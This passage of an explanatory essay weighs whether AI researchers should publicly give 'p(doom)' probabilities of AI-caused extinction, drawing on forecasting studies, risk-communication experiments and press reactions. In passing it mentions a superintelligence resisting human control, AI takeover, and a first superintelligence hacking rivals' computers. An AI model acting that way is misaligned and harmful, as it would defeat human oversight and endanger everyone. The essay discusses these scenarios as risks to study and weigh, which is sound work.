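Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, a government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly owes them an explanation, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not enough. For this reason, they ask for evidence that the risk is high before a government restricts AI, and they don't discuss possible underestimates.

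But if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low. As a reader commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, uncertainty also undermines their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why governments shouldn't also make sure that their policies would help if the risk is high. Deciding not to regulate also exposes people, without their consent, to whatever risk there is.

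Governments already use estimates for events with few precedents. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

Defenders of forecasting add that a word like "negligible" is also an estimate, only a vaguer one. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, which might call for different decisions. Numbers also make changes of opinion visible. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while press commentators were still disagreeing about it. The invasion began 13 days later. But Metaculus users could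 draw on troop movements and earlier wars, so their success is only weak evidence that forecasters can estimate the risk of extinction as well.

Alexander agrees that a probability doesn't show how much the speaker knows. A person should give heads a 50% probability both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind the number has to ask the speaker.

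In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) divide confidence in an estimate into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and how far new information might change the estimate. In their experiment, each affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. A p(doom) of 10% does poorly on the first two, because the evidence is thin and informed people's estimates range from well below 1% to far above 10%. The third matters to a minister deciding whether to wait for better evidence, and the 2023 study of sceptics and concerned experts suggests that several more years may not settle much.

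### Expected value and Pascal's wager

The usual reason for acting on an uncertain risk is expected value, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Gowers uses this reasoning to estimate that reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This assumes that the effort can only help. If a policy has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected number of lives saved falls to about 1.6 million.

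In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones does the same kind of calculation in dollars. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If the catastrophe would occur within two decades, Jones writes, this could justify spending 5% of national income every year, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. By comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of its income during the Covid pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

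An error in the probability changes the justified spending by the same factor. If the risk is 0.01% instead of 1%, removing it is worth $1,000 per person instead of $100,000. Narayanan and Kapoor consider unfounded estimates dangerous because even a 1% risk would seem to justify measures as drastic as stopping AI development.

A rough figure is enough for cheap measures, though. At $10 million per life, a programme that costs $100 per person is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's chance of dying by one in 100,000. Someone who shares the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% could support it if it removed about a hundredth of the risk. A ban on advanced AI that cost $20,000 per person would have to lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points. That is more than the sceptics' entire estimate, so whether to adopt the ban depends on whose estimate is right.

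Narayanan and Kapoor also compare some of this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they give up for it. If extinction also counts as the loss of everyone who might ever be born, almost any probability above zero makes preventing it the top priority. But Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of his scenarios even if future generations count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reject the argument from future people as a guide for democratic governments, because following it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Both replies answer the comparison with Pascal,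 but they still depend on an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

### Questions with answers

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful, because forecasters can build a track record on them. But it is hard to find questions that are both clear and important. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

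Estimates for smaller disasters are closer to what governments need to know. In the ninth LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. In the XPT, by contrast, superforecasters' extinction estimates were well below the experts'. Respondents to the LEAP survey most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure.

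Experts also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it ever happened, would come by 2031. Together, the two medians imply a probability of roughly 15% by then. The Delphi panel in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* was far more pessimistic. If the 18 risks it put above 10% for 2030 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome would be about 85%. The panel also counted harms such as the collapse of democratic norms, which explains some of the difference. By 2031 it should be clear which group was closer on deaths and financial damage.

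Harford notes that we might learn something about larger losses from smaller ones. How much we can learn depends on whether the same process causes both. Small asteroid impacts are informative about large ones because the physics is the same, but a faulty power-grid controller and a superintelligence that resists human control may have little in common. Even so, a good record of forecasting failures like the controller's would be better evidence of judgment about AI than a record of forecasting elections.

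Forecasts of what a policy would do are harder to score, because nobody sees what would have happened without it. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, according to Alexander. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes with an AI model's forecasts. A model could forecast well in Freeciv, where the rules are fixed, and still be wrong about the effects of a real treaty on AI.

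## What happens when a researcher gives a number to a reporter or a legislator

A p(doom) figure shows what the speaker believes, even if it is too unreliable to guide policy. Defenders of sharing such figures think the public has a right to know this, especially when the speaker helps to build advanced AI. Critics reply that a percentage misleads most people who hear it.

### The case for candour

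People who live next to a chemical plant have a strong claim to know if its engineers think it may explode, even if the engineers can't prove it. If superintelligence could kill everyone, then everyone has the same claim to know what AI developers think. So it matters whether Coxon was right that senior researchers speak more mildly to the press than to each other.

A researcher could try to meet this obligation in words, but people interpret words about probability very differently. *Words of Estimative Probability* gives an example from Kent's time as a senior CIA analyst. In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds he had in mind, Kent said about 65%, which was much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what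 odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

People still interpreted the same phrase differently in a later CIA survey, where only 49% of analysts and 55% of policy officials gave a figure within ten points of their group's most common answer. Friedman, Baker and colleagues describe a more serious misunderstanding before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the plan's chances at about 30% but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good.

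Numbers also make it easier to hold people to account. If a researcher calls AI "risky" in 2023 and again in 2026, nobody can tell how much their view changed in between, but a researcher who moves from 10% to 50% has to explain why. Although nobody can score a forecast of extinction in the usual way, people can compare it with what the speaker does. A senator could ask Hubinger why he works for a company that builds AI when he thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone.

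Finally, supporters of stating numbers argue that if a reporter asks a researcher how likely AI is to kill everyone, and the researcher has a figure in mind, a vague answer gives the reporter a false impression. A LessWrong post, *In partial defence of p(doom)*, adds that a number prompts people to ask "why?", and that the reasons matter far more than the number. Most people have never heard the arguments, and learning that a Nobel-winning scientist takes those arguments seriously may persuade them to listen.

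The post's author gives a p(doom) of about 80% but admits to being badly calibrated on such questions. The author also agrees with critics that the term "p(doom)" is not worth spreading and that the number is of little use between people who already know the arguments.

### Whether a plain warning is enough

Researchers can be candid without giving a percentage. Hubinger was already candid when he said that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill all humans, before he added a number. He also admitted that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. That admission may be more useful than his estimate, because he is in a good position to know whether a plan exists.

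Warnings without a number can also reach a huge audience. Coxon gave no probability in his widely quoted passages, yet his posts spread further than earlier warnings. Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable resignations or group statements about safety from leading AI companies since 2023. In one, a July 2026 letter, more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. According to Axios, Coxon's warning became much more explosive once Hubinger backed it. But Hubinger both gave a number and held a senior position, so we can't tell which made the difference. Harford suggests that the timing may have mattered too, since the posts followed an AI-powered hack of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

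A warning that something "could" happen fits a chance of one in a million as well as a chance of 90%. People often misread even phrases with defined meanings. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked more than 11,000 people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives its probability phrases fixed meanings. The panel uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%, but most participants took it to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% of people interpreted the phrases as the panel intended. When the researchers printed the numbers beside the words, the share rose to 40%.

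People also overestimated the low probabilities, so a researcher who says "very unlikely" instead of "2%" to avoid alarming anyone may leave listeners with a higher figure in mind. Giving numbers only partly helps, since most people still misread the phrases even when the numbers are shown with them.

Kent demanded clear odds from analysts except when they had too little evidence to estimate a probability. In that case, he wanted them to write only that the event was "possible", without adding "serious" or "remote". A researcher with no settled view of the risk could honestly do the same, but one who privately believes the risk is 50% could not, because "possible" sounds much milder than that. To be candid, researchers who have a view therefore have to convey roughly how large they think the risk is. They can do this without a percentage, for instance by saying that extinction is about as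 likely as rolling a six on a die.

### Authority without evidence

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that most people who hear "10%" from Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, will assume it is an expert estimate. Gold, who builds computing infrastructure for AI, contrasts Hubinger with epidemiologists during the Covid pandemic, who could study earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. He adds that Hubinger finished college only in 2019. Gold also endorses an essay by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who thinks it irresponsible for technologists to spread fear in this way. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that when a well-known expert gives one, people can judge it only by the expert's reputation.

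Gold wants researchers to warn people and explain how things could go wrong, but without "a made-up probability". Leaving out the number would solve only part of the problem. If Hubinger had said only that AI could kill everyone, people would still have believed him partly because of his job. A percentage may persuade them further by making a guess look like a measurement.

Intelligence officials have also long worried that numbers create a false sense of rigour. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* by giving people fictional proposals, such as a mission to rescue hostages in Syria. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, and others read that there was a 65% chance. If the officials were right, the second group should have been readier to act and less interested in waiting for more information.

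In two groups, support for action was lower when probabilities were given as numbers instead of words. Among 199 students at a US military college, most of them serving officers, average support for a proposed mission was 5.33 on a seven-point scale with words and 4.52 with numbers. Support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among 1,458 people recruited online, support for action fell by 0.45 points across three proposals. In the study's main sample of 208 national security officials, it fell by only 0.10, which could easily be chance.

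These results count against the idea that a percentage makes people credulous, but they don't settle whether a p(doom) figure would. Every participant read that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information, a warning that news headlines about AI often omit. It is also unclear what caution would mean in AI policy, since a cautious legislator might want to delay either the next AI model or a law against it.

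Insiders can answer the charge of borrowed authority by offering evidence that outsiders lack. The main complaint about Coxon in a second Fortune article (2026) was that he had not done this. The article noted that he had not proposed a law or described specific failures at Anthropic. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" because he gave no proof of negligence that anyone could act on. A checkable account of a safety test that the company had ignored would have answered that complaint in a way that a probability could not.

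### How listeners hear a percentage

When Lina Khan gave a p(doom) of 15% in 2023, she presented it as optimistic, and it is fairly low among people who give such figures. Axios instead compared Hubinger's estimate to a warning about aircraft safety. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't know how to make it safe. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, went further and described the Anthropic statements in his headline as a threat to kill billions of people.

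Newport's headline presents a fear as a threat, but the Boeing comparison is mostly fair. If Hubinger means his figure literally, he is describing something far worse than a plane crash, and the people at risk have not agreed to take that risk. The comparison is misleading in that a Boeing safety chief would base the figure on test data and a century of accident records, and Hubinger has neither.

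If a researcher uses 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty, as Axios says some do, the public will hear a more definite claim than the speaker intends. The speaker could fix this by giving a range. Many experts fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does.

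In four online experiments, 4,249 people read short news-style texts containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some also saw a numerical range, and others saw a sentence explaining that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Compared with giving no uncertainty, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and had practically no effect on trust in the source. The sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. In a further experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on trust in the number or the source.

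*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with Covid statistics and 10,519 participants. Older research on environmental health risks was less encouraging. A review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, reports that across several studies, between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

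The experiments by van der Bles and colleagues also showed that adding only the word "estimated" to a figure didn't make people see it as less certain. Hubinger's "I personally think" may have had just as little effect.

The trust experiments on unemployment and Covid all used quantities that statisticians can measure, and the ranges were often narrow, such as about 1.41 million to 1.56 million for unemployment. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction between 1% and 50% admits far more uncertainty and might lose more trust.

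### P(doom) as a badge

King wants to reduce the risk from AI, and in *Stop talking about p(doom)* he says the term is getting in the way. He calls it a shibboleth, a word that marks the speaker as a member of a group. People who worry about AI celebrate when a powerful person uses it, and their opponents use it to dismiss them all as "doomers". Most people also find it odd to put a percentage on a belief. King argues that if they hear an odd kind of number supporting an odd claim, they will reject both.

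King points out that campaigners persuaded the world to take climate change, nuclear war and asteroids seriously while keeping most of their probability estimates in academic settings. For general audiences, he recommends phrases like "It's risky" and "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." Coxon used almost the same words in a post that went viral, which fits King's advice, but one post is weak evidence. King calls his argument "complete speculation", informed by many disputes on Twitter.

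One reader replied that when a researcher says "It's risky," people can answer that every technology is risky and we are still alive. The researcher can then respond only by saying how risky AI is, which brings probabilities back. The same reader thought that believing AI might kill everyone sets people apart far more than using the term "p(doom)" does.

Yudkowsky also dislikes p(doom), although many people assume he invented it. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he explains why. He argues that a useful figure would depend on what people do about AI, and that people with the same figure may have completely different views of the danger, as Anna and Ben did earlier. He says his own sense of the risk is too rough for a percentage, and that forcing it into one might distort his thinking. He also thinks most people lack the training to give a meaningful probability.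 Finally, he objects that people now exchange p(doom) figures like astrological signs, as part of their identity, and that this puts pressure on their thinking.

A second experiment by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser gives some support to the third and fourth objections. They asked national security officials and online participants 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases ranging from "remote" to "almost certain". After the researchers converted all the answers to a common scale, the officials who used percentages scored 14% worse on average, and the online participants 11% worse. They scored worse because they gave more extreme answers. But the effect came mainly from the weakest forecasters. Among people who scored better than the median, those who used percentages did about as well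 as those who used words.

So asking for a number may push an untrained researcher towards an overconfident answer, which could be 1% as easily as 95%. That doesn't mean people should avoid numbers. As one reader of Yudkowsky's thread objected, people can use numbers to check whether their beliefs are consistent, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain in the thread why the harm outweighs that benefit.

The fifth objection applies mainly to insiders, since a senator who asks for a p(doom) probably isn't trying to find out which group the researcher belongs to. But *In partial defence of p(doom)* unintentionally shows how easily the number becomes a test, because it takes an answer below 1% from someone at an AI company as a sign that the person doesn't know the arguments or is "maybe dumb in some ways". Researchers who expect that reaction have a reason to say 5% in public even if they believe 0.5%.

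### Marketing and distraction

Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before Anthropic was due to go public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Axios reports that many people took the post for either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". Those who suspect marketing think that saying a product might destroy the world makes it seem very powerful, and therefore more valuable to investors.

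Coxon doesn't fit this theory well, because he gave up his unvested equity. Hubinger still works for Anthropic, but he told investors that the company doesn't know how to control what it hopes to build. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, explains how people can sincerely fear a technology and still race to build it. Many AI researchers believe that the first superintelligence will stop everyone else from building another, by hacking their computers if necessary. Anyone who believes this and trusts their own company more than its rivals has a reason to hurry.

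A researcher can sincerely believe a number and still have a conflict of interest. People can honestly overestimate how powerful their own work will become, and a company can promote employees whose honest opinions help it. Reporters can address this by stating the speaker's financial interest beside the number and by asking for estimates from people who have no such interest.

Critics also worry that talk of extinction distracts from other problems. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Shendruk makes a similar complaint and lists some current harms, including a scam that used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Harford thinks AI companies are distracting people from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

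*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, or read nothing. The items about the threat to humanity made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result was borderline significant and didn't recur in the larger experiment that followed. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

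This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, in which readers have a fixed amount of worry and worrying about extinction uses it up. But Hoes and Gilardi used news stories that contained no p(doom) figures, and they measured opinions soon after people read the stories. Extinction could also crowd out other subjects in newspapers, which have limited space, and in legislatures, which have limited time, even if ordinary readers go on worrying about those subjects.

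### Other ways to answer

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has refused to give an interviewer his p(doom). He said that he was not very confident in his answer and that the habit of demanding quick estimates makes them seem more important than they are. Because he gave these reasons, a listener is unlikely to mistake his refusal for a lack of concern. Nanda has also told the press that the risk is 10% or more, which suggests that he objects more to false precision than to numbers themselves.

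The LessWrong writer who reproduced Yudkowsky's thread recommends answering with a range, such as "somewhere between X and Y%", because a single figure implies too much precision and people interpret words differently. Even a range as wide as 1% to 50% rules out both the view that the risk is negligible and the view that doom is nearly certain, although a commenter on King's post complained that an estimate is useless if it might be wrong by a factor of ten. The main weakness of a range in the press is that a headline writer can quote one end and leave out the other.

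Paul Christiano now avoids percentages in some of his public statements. In the warning that Chivers reported, he names an event, losing control of AI, and a rough period, but his phrase "meaningful risk" is vague in the same way as Kent's "serious possibility". Christiano gave a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in 2023, and a reader can't tell whether "meaningful" is higher or lower. His conditional statement, which Axios quotes, is clearer. He expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment". A legislator can learn from this what has to change, but not how likely companies are to build superintelligence without that change.

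Yudkowsky would ask people not for p(doom) but for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. An answer such as "none" or "a worldwide ban" shows how the person thinks the danger works, and a legislator can do more with it than with "10%". One commenter recalled a fruitless argument about free speech that ended in agreement once the two sides discussed specific rules for social media. Harford makes a related point with a story about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask what kind of machine would supply it. Even an accurate forecast couldn't have warned them about laptops.

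Other commenters found Yudkowsky's question hard to answer. It doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, which could be one government, the United Nations or the companies themselves. It also treats prevention as all or nothing, although a policy might cut the risk to 10% or to 1%. People who agree on everything else will answer differently if they disagree about which of these counts as "preventing" extinction. One commenter suggested asking instead which policy would be enough that extinction by AI was no longer at or near the top of the world's priorities.

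A legislator can avoid some of these problems by asking for the risk with and without a specific policy, such as the treaty discussed earlier, but then gets two uncertain numbers instead of one. The answer also depends on whether governments would keep to the treaty. An AI researcher who understands how training can go wrong may have no idea about that, and the legislator would do better to ask a diplomat.
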